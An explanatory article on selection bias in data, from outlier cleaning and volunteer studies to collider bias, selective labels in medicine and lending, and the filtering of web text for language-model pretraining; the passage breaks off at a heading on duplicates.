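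They could not decide between two explanations because nobody has a verified, error-free version of these datasets. Errors may really be spread evenly, or the detectors may mostly find the kinds of errors that affect the majority and miss those that affect others. Missing values don't have this problem, since an empty cell is easy to recognize.

The team then measured how cleaning affects trained models, using 26,400 model evaluations. They trained logistic regression, nearest neighbors and boosted decision trees, and compared 100 models per setup with models trained on uncleaned data. They found outliers with the three-standard-deviation rule, the interquartile rule and isolation forest. They replaced outlying values with the column's mean, median or most common value instead of deleting the records, so the results don't show how deletion affects models.

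Replacing outliers reduced accuracy in nearly half of the cases. It had no statistically significant effect on fairness in about 50–60% of cases, depending on the measure, but the significant effects were usually harmful. One measure, equal opportunity, compares how often the model correctly identifies the people in each group who have a good true outcome, such as repaying a loan. For groups defined by a single attribute, replacing outliers widened the gap between groups on this measure in 48.7% of cases and narrowed it in 3.7%. The interquartile rule harmed fairness in 42% of cases, compared with 35% for isolation forest and 28% for the three-standard-deviation rule. The paper attributes this to the large share of records that the interquartile rule wrongly flags.

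The experiments on missing values did involve deletion, because the uncleaned baseline dropped incomplete records from the training data. Filling in the missing values instead reduced accuracy in only 13% of cases, but it does not seem to be a reliable way to make a model fairer. It widened the equal-opportunity gap in 37% of cases and narrowed it in 15%, even though disadvantaged groups had more incomplete records to lose. When the researchers compared groups defined by two attributes, such as Black women and white men, the gap narrowed slightly more often than it widened.

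Guha and colleagues (2024), who reported these results, tested only simple, common cleaning techniques. Choosing carefully among them helped somewhat. For 53 of 60 combinations of dataset, error type and fairness measure, at least one technique did not make fairness worse, but only 17 had a technique that improved both fairness and accuracy. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) later tested cleaning methods against errors that follow a harmful pattern. On a dataset of employees with an error budget of 25%, every cleaning method led to an AUROC below 0.45, which is worse than chance.

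### Equal flag rates do not restore missing people

FairOD is designed to prevent the unequal flagging. It trains an autoencoder with two penalties added to the reconstruction error. The first grows with the correlation between outlier scores and group membership. The second grows as the ranking within a group departs from the one an ordinary autoencoder would give; without it, a detector could equalize flag rates by flagging people at random. FairOD needs group membership for training but not for scoring new records. On six datasets, four of them real, Shekhar and colleagues found that it brought flag rates close to equal and largely preserved the rankings within groups.

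When flag rates are equal across groups, the flagged records have the same mix of groups as the dataset. Flagging 5% of each group in the health survey would mark 40 city records and 10 rural ones. Deleting them would leave 760 and 190, so the rural share would still be 20%. Cleaning then doesn't shrink the rural share further, but if the true share is 50%, the error is as large as before.

An algorithm can instead use deletions to reach a chosen mix. *Exact ratio preservation via outliers for fair k-center clustering* (2026) treats records from the larger groups as outliers until the groups match a target ratio. With a target of equal numbers, it would discard 600 of the survey's 800 city records. The user has to get the right target from another source. The 200 rural records would stay the same, so if rural people with diabetes were harder to reach, the rural diabetes rate would be just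 as wrong as before.

Equal flag rates also don't make the flagged records representative. Organizations often have experts audit flagged cases and then use the results as training data. Shekhar and colleagues prove that if a detector does better than random choice and flags groups at equal rates, then in at least one group, true outliers make up a larger share of the flagged records than of the group as a whole. A useful detector should have this effect, but a model trained only on the audited cases would overestimate the risk in that group.

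### Wrong labels leave a record to inspect

Methods that score individual records can work well on wrong labels, because the faulty records are in the dataset. One approach uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on a test example would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. The influence of training example $j$ on test example $k$ is approximately

$$-\nabla L_k^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_j$$

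where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the model's parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that the training example makes the test error worse.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested this on images of handwritten fours and nines. They relabeled 20% of the 5,949 nines in the training data as fours, then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the model misclassified. A threshold of 0.5 flagged almost 90% of the false labels (roughly 1,070) and only 0.40% of the correct ones (roughly 42), so about 96% of the flags were right.

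If the researchers had removed those nines instead of relabeling them, there would have been no mislabeled images to find or score. The method also relies on test images with trustworthy labels, because it starts from the model's mistakes on them.

Detection is harder with more complex data. When Jørgensen and colleagues relabeled 20% of positive cases as negative in a set of chest X-rays, the false labels again tended to have higher influence than the correct ones, but the two groups' values overlapped much more. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had false labels. One possible reason is that the team computed $H$ only for the network's last layer, because the full calculation would have required too much computation.

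Confident learning, a more established method, compares each label with the probabilities predicted by a model that did not train on that record. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) adapted it to estimate whether labeling errors in images are concentrated in one group. But confident learning can miss most real errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reviewed 40,000 scanned pages from a standard test set and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of them. With its default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. A newer audit in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) raises fewer false alarms. In tests on noisy labels, 94% of its flags were correct, compared with 85% for confident learning.

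Flagging correct labels as errors matters because deleting suspected label errors is again a form of selection, one that depends on the outcome. Models tend to be less confident about rare classes, so they are more likely to flag correct labels there. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* with a toy dataset in which one class makes up 10% of the records and each class has five wrong labels. The ten records that a standard detector scored as most suspect all came from the small class, so at least five of them had correct labels. After the researchers calibrated the model, adjusting its confidence to match how often it was right, the detector flagged records from both classes. They warn that without calibration, filtering might remove a minority class or group entirely.

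## How people and outcomes go unrecorded

Most selection happens long before anyone cleans a dataset. People turn down an invitation to take part, stay away from the hospital that keeps the records, or die before a study begins. Doctors, lenders and investigators learn the outcomes only of the cases they chose to look into.

### Volunteers

UK Biobank is a research project that holds medical, genetic and lifestyle data on about 500,000 people. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) compares those who joined with those who did not. The project mailed invitations to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centers, and 503,317 of them (5.45%) joined between 2006 and 2010. The rate was 6.4% for women and 5.1% for men. It was 9% for people aged 60 or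 over and 3% for those aged 40 to 44. It was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived.

Participants were also healthier than the people around them. The first two rows of the table below come from *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024), which used census records for the same age range and areas. The other rows come from Fry and colleagues, who used a national health survey.

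| | UK Biobank | Comparison population |
|---|---|---|
| Reports poor health | 4.4% | 9.3% |
| Owns home | 89.9% | 73.6% |
| Smokes (men aged 45–54) | 15% | 22% |
| Smokes (women aged 45–54) | 11% | 20% |
| Obese (men aged 45–54) | 25.6% | 31.5% |
| Has cardiovascular disease (men aged 45–54) | 4.6% | 10.9% |

At ages 70 to 74, death rates were 46.2% lower among male participants than among men in general, and 55.5% lower among female participants than among women in general.

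The people who look like outliers in UK Biobank are the ones it has too few of. A 62-year-old homeowner who doesn't smoke is not an outlier there or anywhere else, but a person in poor health can be. On a three-point scale where 1 means poor health, the census sample has a mean of 2.625 and a standard deviation of 0.648, so a person in poor health is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. UK Biobank has a mean of 2.701 and a standard deviation of 0.546, which puts a person in poor health 3.1 standard deviations below. A rule that flags anyone more than three standard deviations from the mean would therefore flag every UK Biobank participant in poor health, roughly 21,500 people, but nobody in the census sample.

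Even the sick people who take part may not be typical of sick people in general. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (Barry, Gholipourshahraki and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which UK Biobank participants with schizophrenia had milder symptoms and lower genetic risk scores than expected.

Researchers agree that UK Biobank can't be used to measure how common a disease is, but they disagree about whether it can reveal how risk factors relate to disease. Fry and colleagues argue that it can, because those relationships may hold well beyond the people studied. Van Alten and colleagues tested this idea by comparing 21 associations between pairs of characteristics in UK Biobank and in the census, and all 21 differed. In the census, people in poor health were 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work, compared with 30 points in UK Biobank.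 People born before 1950 were about 5 points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely in UK Biobank.

An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a study invites 10,000 younger and 10,000 older people, and 10% of the younger group and 15% of the older group are ill. Among the young, 4% of healthy people and 3% of ill people join. Among the old, 9% of healthy people and 4% of ill people join. The study ends up with 390 younger participants, of whom 30 are ill (7.7%), and 825 older ones, of whom 60 are ill (7.3%), so illness looks slightly rarer among older people.

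The general rule concerns the odds ratio, which is the odds of illness among older people divided by the odds among younger people. Write $s_{11}$ for the selection probability of people who are old and ill, $s_{10}$ for old and healthy, $s_{01}$ for young and ill, and $s_{00}$ for young and healthy. Then

$$\mathrm{OR}_{\text{dataset}} = \mathrm{OR}_{\text{population}} \times \frac{s_{11}\, s_{00}}{s_{10}\, s_{01}}$$

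In the example, the population's odds ratio is 1.59 and the fraction is $(0.04 \times 0.04)/(0.09 \times 0.03) = 0.59$, so the dataset's odds ratio is 0.94. If illness had reduced participation by the same proportion at every age, the fraction would be 1 and the dataset's odds ratio would equal the population's, however few people joined.

Volunteering can badly distort some associations and barely affect others. Earlier studies of risk factors for death found that volunteering made little difference in UK Biobank, and van Alten and colleagues mostly agree, except on physical activity. Completely inactive people were estimated to die at 1.34 times the rate of the most active before adjusting for who had volunteered, and at 2.03 times the rate afterward.

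### Hospital patients and other colliders

Hospital records leave out people who never needed a bed or never got one. Selection depends on illness, so hospital admission is a collider whenever two illnesses both influence it. The statistician Joseph Berkson described the problem in 1946, but for decades nobody demonstrated it with real data.

Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, did so with household interviews of 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital during the previous six months. One comparison concerned respiratory disease and diseases of the bones and organs of movement:

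| | All people interviewed | Recently in hospital | Share in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 17 | 5 | 29.4% |
| Respiratory disease only | 207 | 15 | 7.2% |
| Bone or movement disease only | 184 | 18 | 9.8% |
| Neither | 2,376 | 219 | 9.2% |

The odds ratio between the two diseases was 1.06 among everyone interviewed, meaning almost no association. Among the hospital patients it was 4.06, because people with both diseases were about three times as likely as anyone else to have been admitted. For a second pair of conditions, fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the odds ratio was lower in hospital (0.37) than in the population (1.89). Only five hospital patients had the first pair of conditions and only one had the second, so the exact size of both hospital odds ratios means little.

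A false negative association is easiest to understand when either of two conditions is enough to bring a patient to a clinic. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* gives the example of students who look for a link between gout and rheumatoid arthritis in a rheumatology clinic. Patients there who don't have gout must have another reason to attend, and rheumatoid arthritis is a common one, so gout seems to protect against rheumatoid arthritis even if the two are unrelated.

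The choice of comparison group can have the same effect. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes two analyses of whether malaria makes children more prone to salmonella infection. Malaria appeared protective (odds ratio 0.4) when the researchers compared children who had salmonella with uninfected children, but harmful (odds ratio 1.9) when the comparison group was children with other bacterial infections.

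Early research on COVID-19 had to rely on samples of this kind. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified version of British testing up to late April 2020, when tests went to front-line health workers and to people ill enough to need a hospital. The data therefore included mild infections among health workers but not among other people. This makes health workers seem to get milder disease, even if their heavier exposure to the virus actually makes them sicker.

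The team also checked how selective testing was in UK Biobank, where 1,410 of 486,967 participants had a COVID-19 test on record at the time. Of the 2,556 characteristics they examined, 811 were associated with having had a test, including frailty, medication, air pollution, ancestry and diet. Any of the 811 could therefore show a false or distorted association with infection among the people tested.

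In the best-known case, some hospitals had surprisingly few smokers among their COVID-19 patients, which led to reports that smoking might protect against infection. Griffith and colleagues assumed that smoking had no effect on infection, that 27% of the population smoked and that 5% of the sample did. They then varied the other influences on selection. In 40% of the combinations, selection alone at least doubled or halved smokers' apparent odds of infection. Quite ordinary selection could therefore have produced the reports, but the 40% is not the probability that they were wrong, because nobody knows which combinations were realistic.

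Later evidence is consistent with that explanation. *The association of smoking status with SARS‐CoV‐2 infection, hospitalization and mortality* reviewed 233 studies. In the 17 better studies that it could combine, smokers were less likely to test positive but seemed more likely to get tested. If smokers often sought tests for coughs caused by smoking, more of their tests would come back negative.

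Denmark's national registers let researchers run the same analysis with and without selection. In *Investigation of potential collider bias in estimating the association between long-term exposure*, Zhang, Andersen and colleagues (2025) followed 3.7 million residents to see whether those who lived with more fine-particle air pollution were more likely to die of COVID-19. The hazard ratio here is the factor by which the death rate changes with each additional 0.55 micrograms of particles per cubic meter.

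| People analyzed | Number | COVID-19 deaths | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents aged 30 or over | 3,721,810 | 2,557 | 1.23 (1.04–1.44) |
| People who tested positive | 138,742 | 2,549 | 1.08 (0.93–1.26) |
| Hospital patients with COVID-19 | 11,270 | 1,869 | 1.04 (0.87–1.24) |

The first two rows contain almost the same deaths. Only the comparison group changed, and the association shrank to a level that could be due to chance. The study attributes the decline to collider bias, but that may explain only part of it. Pollution could also raise the death rate by making infection more likely, and an analysis that starts with infected people leaves out this effect even if it is unbiased. The second analysis measures only the risk of death after infection, so anyone who reads it as the total effect of pollution will underestimate the danger.

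### Drop-out and survival

A study can start with a representative sample and become biased as participants drop out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants develop depression, and 30% of them stop responding, compared with 10% of the others. The final survey then has 140 people with depression and 720 without, a rate of 16% instead of 20%. Outlier detection would miss this because the answers are normal both from those who left and from those who stayed.

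Habits that affect health often also affect whether people reply to surveys. Sackett cites a postal survey of American veterans in which 85% of non-smokers but only 67% of cigarette smokers returned the questionnaire within 30 days.

Large projects add selection steps as they go. *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank* describes how, from 2014, UK Biobank invited some participants back for scans of the heart, abdomen and brain. People in the scan data had therefore volunteered at least twice. Barry and colleagues report how such repeated selection affected a search for genes linked to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which UK Biobank measured again at follow-up. The original analysis found 11 locations in the genome. Three remained after other researchers corrected for nonresponse, using people's record of skipping survey questions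 to model who had failed to answer. The correction relies on strong assumptions, so some of the other eight may be real.

People who died before recruitment are also missing from the data. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* introduced Delphi-2M, an AI model trained on the disease histories of 402,799 UK Biobank participants to predict more than 1,000 diseases. Participants had to be alive to join, mostly between the ages of 40 and 70, so their histories before that point include illnesses but no deaths. Fatal diseases such as some cancers also appear too rarely in those years, because many people who had them died before they could join. The recorded death rate jumps from zero at recruitment, and a model may learn to associate the jump with whatever the project measured that day.

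UK Biobank's disease data come from family doctors, hospitals, registries and participants' own reports, but not every source was available for every person. Delphi-2M learned this pattern of missing sources. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher on average for people who already had another hospital record. For septicemia, a dangerous blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of recorded cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher. Some of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but some of it only reflects whose hospital records UK Biobank had.

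Delphi-2M did nearly as well on Danish registry data as on UK Biobank, with an average AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.69. This is good evidence that the model learned real disease patterns. The result doesn't show that its predicted rates are right, because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks people.

### Selective labels

Sometimes a dataset includes everyone but is missing some people's outcomes, as with the emergency patients whom doctors never catheterized. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalized this as the selective labels problem in 2017. It also arises when judges decide whom to release before trial, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come back to court.

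Let $S = 1$ now mean that someone's outcome is known. The risk among all people with recorded features $x$ is an average over those with and without a known outcome:

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = P(y=1 \mid x, S=1)\,P(S=1 \mid x) + P(y=1 \mid x, S=0)\,P(S=0 \mid x)$$

The file contains every term on the right except $P(y=1 \mid x, S=0)$, the risk among people whose outcome nobody checked. If the decision depended only on $x$, this would equal the risk among those with known outcomes. But doctors and judges usually also use information that isn't in the file.

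Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a new system would decide better than people do. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the decision process the new system is meant to improve. If the system would release a defendant whom the judge detained, there is no outcome to check that decision against.

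### Heart disease that an ECG cannot show

The emergency-department study by Schubert and colleagues explains why models trained on catheterized patients did worse than chance on untested ones. Let $\pi$ be the share of all patients who have hidden disease, the kind that leaves no trace on the ECG. Among patients with ECG $x$, doctors test a share $a(x)$ of those who have hidden disease and a share $b(x)$ of those who do not. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of hidden disease among tested patients:

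$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{a(x)}{b(x)}$$

Hidden disease is unrelated to the ECG in the population, but $a(x)/b(x)$ can vary with the ECG, which creates a link among tested patients. In the simulation behind the earlier table of risks, 32% of all patients have hidden disease. Among patients with the most normal ECGs, doctors test 81.5% of those who have it, usually because of some other warning sign, and 13.5% of the rest. As a result, 74% of the tested patients in this group have hidden disease, compared with 9% of the untested ones. Among patients with the most abnormal ECGs, doctors test 90% whether or not they have hidden disease, so the share among tested patients stays at 32%. This difference produces the reversed ranking in the table.

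The reversal requires both targeted testing and disease that doesn't show on the ECG. The simulated model ranked untested patients correctly when testing was random or when every case showed on the ECG. When testing was fully targeted, its ranking fell below chance once hidden disease made up about 35–40% of all cases.

The three models trained on real catheterized patients also did worse than chance at predicting which untested patients would die within 30 days (AUROCs of 0.387 to 0.442), so the failure doesn't depend on how the researchers defined a cardiac event.

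They then trained models to recognize a different disease, using 17,958 ECGs from 17,016 patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China, all of whom later had their arteries examined. They trained a separate model for each type of acute coronary syndrome and applied each model to the untested American patients.

| What the model learned to recognize | AUROC for cardiac events, untested patients | Event rate, lowest to highest tenth of scores |
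|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.709 | 2.7% to 30.5% |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 | High at both ends |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 | 34.3% to 5.7% |

Unstable angina is a shortage of blood to the heart that has not yet killed a detectable amount of heart muscle, and it often leaves the ECG normal. The patients the model rated safest had six times as many cardiac events as those it rated most at risk.

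This fits the theory, but the labels may also have contributed. In the Chongqing data, patients with a full heart attack counted as negative examples of unstable angina, so a model could score well by treating signs of a heart attack as evidence against the diagnosis. Such a model would rank high-risk patients below low-risk ones even without selective testing. The unstable-angina model also did worse than chance on cardiac events among catheterized patients, with an AUROC of 0.402. The three models trained to predict a stent or bypass are better evidence that selection caused the reversal, because they ranked tested patients well and failed only on the untested.

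### Loans that nobody made

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* lists lending, medical treatment, college admission and bail among the many decisions that rely on estimated risk. The following numbers are invented, but the situation is common.

Suppose a bank records only whether an applicant's income is high or low. Its loan officers also talk to applicants and sometimes learn of a warning sign, such as a job about to end, that they don't write down. Of applicants with a warning sign, 60% would default, compared with 10% of the others. The sign is present in 400 of 1,000 high-income applicants and 700 of 1,000 low-income applicants. Officers accept 90% of the applicants without a sign. Of those with a sign, they accept 10% of high-income applicants and no low-income applicants.

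| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default if accepted | 300 (30.0%) | 450 (45.0%) |
| Accepted | 580 | 270 |
| Defaults the bank sees | 78 (13.4%) | 27 (10.0%) |
| Rejected applicants who would have defaulted | 222 of 420 (52.9%) | 423 of 730 (57.9%) |

The overall default rate in the bank's records is 12.4%, but it would be 37.5% if the bank accepted every applicant. The records also show the income groups in the wrong order of default risk, because officers were stricter with low-income applicants and so the ones they accepted were safer.

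Now suppose the bank replaces its officers with a model trained on these 850 loans and sets it to accept anyone whose estimated risk is below 15%. The model accepts all 2,000 applicants, and 750 of them default. A test on a held-back share of the old loans would not have revealed this risk, because those borrowers had also passed an interview. Outlier detection would also have missed it, because the old file contains only real loans with ordinary incomes and a plausible number of defaults.

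### Police stops and fraud investigations

Investigators record an offense only where they look for one. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues studied 760,489 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 because they suspected a pedestrian of carrying an illegal weapon. The researchers estimated the chance that each stop would turn up a weapon, based on the place and the officers' stated reasons. The 4.8% of stops with a chance of at least 10% produced 46% of the weapons found. If police had made only these stops, the share of people stopped who were neither Black nor Hispanic would have risen from 9% to 23%.

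A dataset of all the stops therefore gives a very different picture of who comes under suspicion than a dataset of only the well-founded stops. The researchers note that the second dataset is still affected by selection, because it depends on which neighborhoods the police patrolled. It omits people who carried weapons where no officer was looking.

Dutch cities have trained models on investigations of this kind. Rotterdam used one from 2017 to 2021 to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city trained it on 12,707 past investigations, which were not a random sample of recipients, and gave it 315 pieces of information about each person. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch raised a person's score. Rotterdam's audit office had warned in 2021 that the system could produce biased results,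 and the city suspended it that year.

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a simpler model for assessing new welfare applications. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw followed the project and reported on it in 2025. The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In tests, the first version wrongly flagged people with a migrant background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training records to even this out. In a live pilot in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

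A model can behave differently on new applicants for reasons other than selection, so the failed correction doesn't prove that selection was to blame. But weights can only change how much each past investigation counts, so they can't supply what investigators would have found among people they never checked.

### Models that choose their own data

Once a model is used to choose whom to investigate, its predictions affect which outcomes enter its next training set. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 welfare recipients, and 10% of recipients in each are overpaid. Investigators have checked 200 people in district A and found 20 overpayments, and checked 100 in district B and found 10. A model that counts unchecked people as correctly paid will estimate overpayment rates of 2% in A and 1% in B. If the city then conducts its next 300 investigations in district A, investigators will find about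 30 more overpayments there. The recorded rates become 5% and 1%, so the evidence for concentrating on A seems stronger, even though the true rate is the same in both districts.

Training the model only on people investigators have checked avoids this mistake, because 10% of checks succeed in both districts, but a small sample can still cause a subtler one. If investigators have checked only 20 people in a district, there is a 12% chance that they found nothing ($0.9^{20} = 0.12$). If the model then estimates a risk of zero, the city will send no more investigators there, and the estimate will never change. A district that looks too risky by chance gets more checks, which soon correct the error. Mistakes that make a group look safe can therefore last much longer than mistakes that make it look dangerous, unless the city also checks some people at random.

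The same can happen in a hospital or a bank. If doctors relied on a model that rated normal ECGs as safe, they would test fewer patients with normal ECGs, and the data would contain fewer cases that could prove the model wrong.

### Adding selection bias on purpose

Investigators rarely have a complete set of outcomes for comparison. Ravishankar and colleagues therefore also created selection bias themselves, so that they knew exactly how much there was and whom it affected. They used public data on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose risk of reoffending the county had assessed with a commercial program called COMPAS. They trained their own models, without the COMPAS scores, to predict whether police would arrest a defendant again within two years. The models used sex, race, age, type of charge and number of earlier offenses.

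In each trial they set aside 20% of the data for testing and changed only the other 80%. Within one group, either all women or white women, they redrew the training records at random so that each record with a new arrest was $\Delta$ times as likely to appear as each record without one. They call the result differential sampling bias. It turns a true risk $p$ into

$$\tilde p = \frac{\Delta p}{\Delta p + 1 - p}$$

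Here selection depends on the outcome, and the ratio of selection probabilities, $\Delta$, is constant within the group. A true risk of 30% appears in the data as 46% when $\Delta$ is 2 and as 81% when it is 10.

The team tried values of $\Delta$ from 1 to 10, ran each setting 100 times, and searched the test data for the group whose arrests the model overestimated most. When the bias affected all women, the search almost always found the right group once $\Delta$ passed a threshold the researchers had calculated in advance. This was true for both logistic regression and random forest, which combines many decision trees.

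When the bias affected only white women and the model was a random forest, the group that the search found overlapped about 90% with the true one. With logistic regression, the overlap stayed near 40% even when the bias was extreme. The logistic regression had one term for sex and one for race but none for the combination, so it spread the error across all women and all white defendants. Adding a term for white women solved the problem. A simple model can therefore spread the effect of selection bias so widely that an auditor sees an error but attributes it to the wrong group.

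The audit worked because the researchers left the test data unaltered. If they had redrawn it in the same way as the training data, the inflated predictions would have matched the inflated arrest rates, and the search would have found nothing wrong.

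## How filters select web text and images for AI models

Developers of language models use software to filter out most of the web pages they collect before training. This kind of selection is easier to study than the selection of volunteers or hospital patients because developers have the rejected pages and can compare them with the ones they kept.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the pretraining data for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of this data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

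| Step | What the software looks for | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl archive | | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language identification | Blocked addresses, odd length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases, text that isn't English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Near duplicates | Almost identical text | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Long strings that occur more than once | 9.7 billion |
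| Final mix | Topic and quality score | 3.15 billion |

The final mix contains about 1.2% of the archive's documents, though many of the removed documents were copies of pages that stayed. As with outlier deletion, a page's chances of passing each step multiply together, so small differences compound. If each of five steps keeps one group's pages 90% as often as another's, the first group's pages are 59% as likely to be included ($0.9^5 = 0.59$).

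### Sites that turn crawlers away

Selection starts before any filter runs, because only pages that a crawler can fetch are collected. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list pages they don't want crawled. Compliance is voluntary, but the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl have complied in tests.

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

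The differences were much larger among the study's 3,668 news outlets. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with only 3.7% of those rated low. A crawler that obeys these blocks can therefore read about 45% of the high-rated outlets and 96% of the low-rated ones. Politically neutral outlets also blocked it far more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

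This pattern is recent. In September 2022, sites with a politically balanced audience blocked Common Crawl about as often as sites with a one-sided audience (2.6% and 3.0%). By 2025, 18.5% of the balanced sites blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of the strongly one-sided ones, and the results for Common Crawl's crawler were similar. Over roughly the same period, the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26% in FineWeb, a widely used English dataset made from Common Crawl. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the drop. Some publishers that block most AI crawlers, including *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, allow OpenAI's under licensing deals, so some models may still be trained on their text.

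The share of FineWeb that passes a popular test of educational quality rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterward, so scoring the remaining pages would not have revealed the change.

Some developers apply opt-outs retroactively. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a multilingual dataset whose developers dropped web pages from sites that blocked Common Crawl's crawler as of July 2024 and from sites with no robots.txt file. The second rule can remove a lot of text whose owners never objected, because 44% of the top million sites had no such file in 2025.

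### Language identification

A language identifier scores how likely each page is to be in a given language. FineWeb kept the pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, about 40% of the total. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes using the other 60% as the starting point for a multilingual dataset.

The identifier also rejects some English. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied whose pages such filters remove. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, identified each owner's interests, occupation and location from that page, and ran ten common filters on another page from the same site. To compare filters with different scoring scales, they removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages under each filter, or fewer where many pages tied.

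One language identifier, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the rejected pages mixed English with another language or repeated the same content in both. Others were in English but full of names of products, people and places that the software didn't recognize as English. East Asian sites were also unusually likely to be about industrial products, a topic that scored low. But pages from Asia still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic.

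Language filters can also remove dialects. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a dataset for a Dutch language model, warns that a language identifier may rate a dialect as "less Dutch" and be more likely to remove it. The developers therefore read examples near each cut-off before setting it. Someone who has only the finished dataset cannot make this check, because the removed text is missing and the remaining pages all look like ordinary Dutch.

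### Rules about form and forbidden words

The next filters apply simple rules about a page's form. A widely copied set from Google DeepMind's Gopher model removes pages that are too short or too long, contain too much repeated text or too many symbols, or lack common words such as "the" and "of". In the study by Lucy and colleagues, these rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from legal sites. Many of the fashion pages were product lists that had probably relied on pictures. By occupation, the removal rate was 42% for jewelry designers and 16% for counselors.

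Rules designed for ordinary prose can remove most of the text in a specialized field. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calculates that such rules would have discarded 80–88% of the web text in each of three categories: science and engineering, code, and mathematics. The model's developers instead sorted pages by field, then filtered each field separately. Rules can also fail when applied to another language. *Fanar* (2025), on an Arabic AI system, shows a high-quality Arabic article that failed a rule from an English pipeline.

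Some pipelines also remove any page that contains a word on a blocklist. C4, an older dataset, exists with and without this step, which makes the effect easy to measure. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) used a classifier to count the documents in each version written in African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. The blocklist removed 7.6% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 37% of those labeled as African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604).

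However, the classifier's label is unreliable. Annotators who speak African American Language found features of it in only 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rap artists. The blocklist removed more of the text that the classifier labels as African American Language, but its effect on genuine African American Language could be larger or smaller than 37%.

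An audit can itself introduce selection through the sentences it compares. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four harm filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages therefore don't show how often the list flags sentences about each group in Common Crawl as a whole.

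Suppose the word list flags 10% of all sentences about each group, while the other filters flag another 3% of sentences about transgender people and 11% of those about cisgender people. Among flagged sentences, the word list's rates would be $10/13 = 77\%$ and $10/21 = 48\%$, almost exactly the reported figures, even though it flags both groups at the same rate overall. The word list's overall rates may well differ between the groups, since earlier research found that such lists suppress harmless text by and about LGBTQ people. An auditor would have to include the sentences that no filter flagged to find out whether they do.

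Stranisci and colleagues also asked two annotators to review 500 sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on ordinary text is probably different.

### Duplicates

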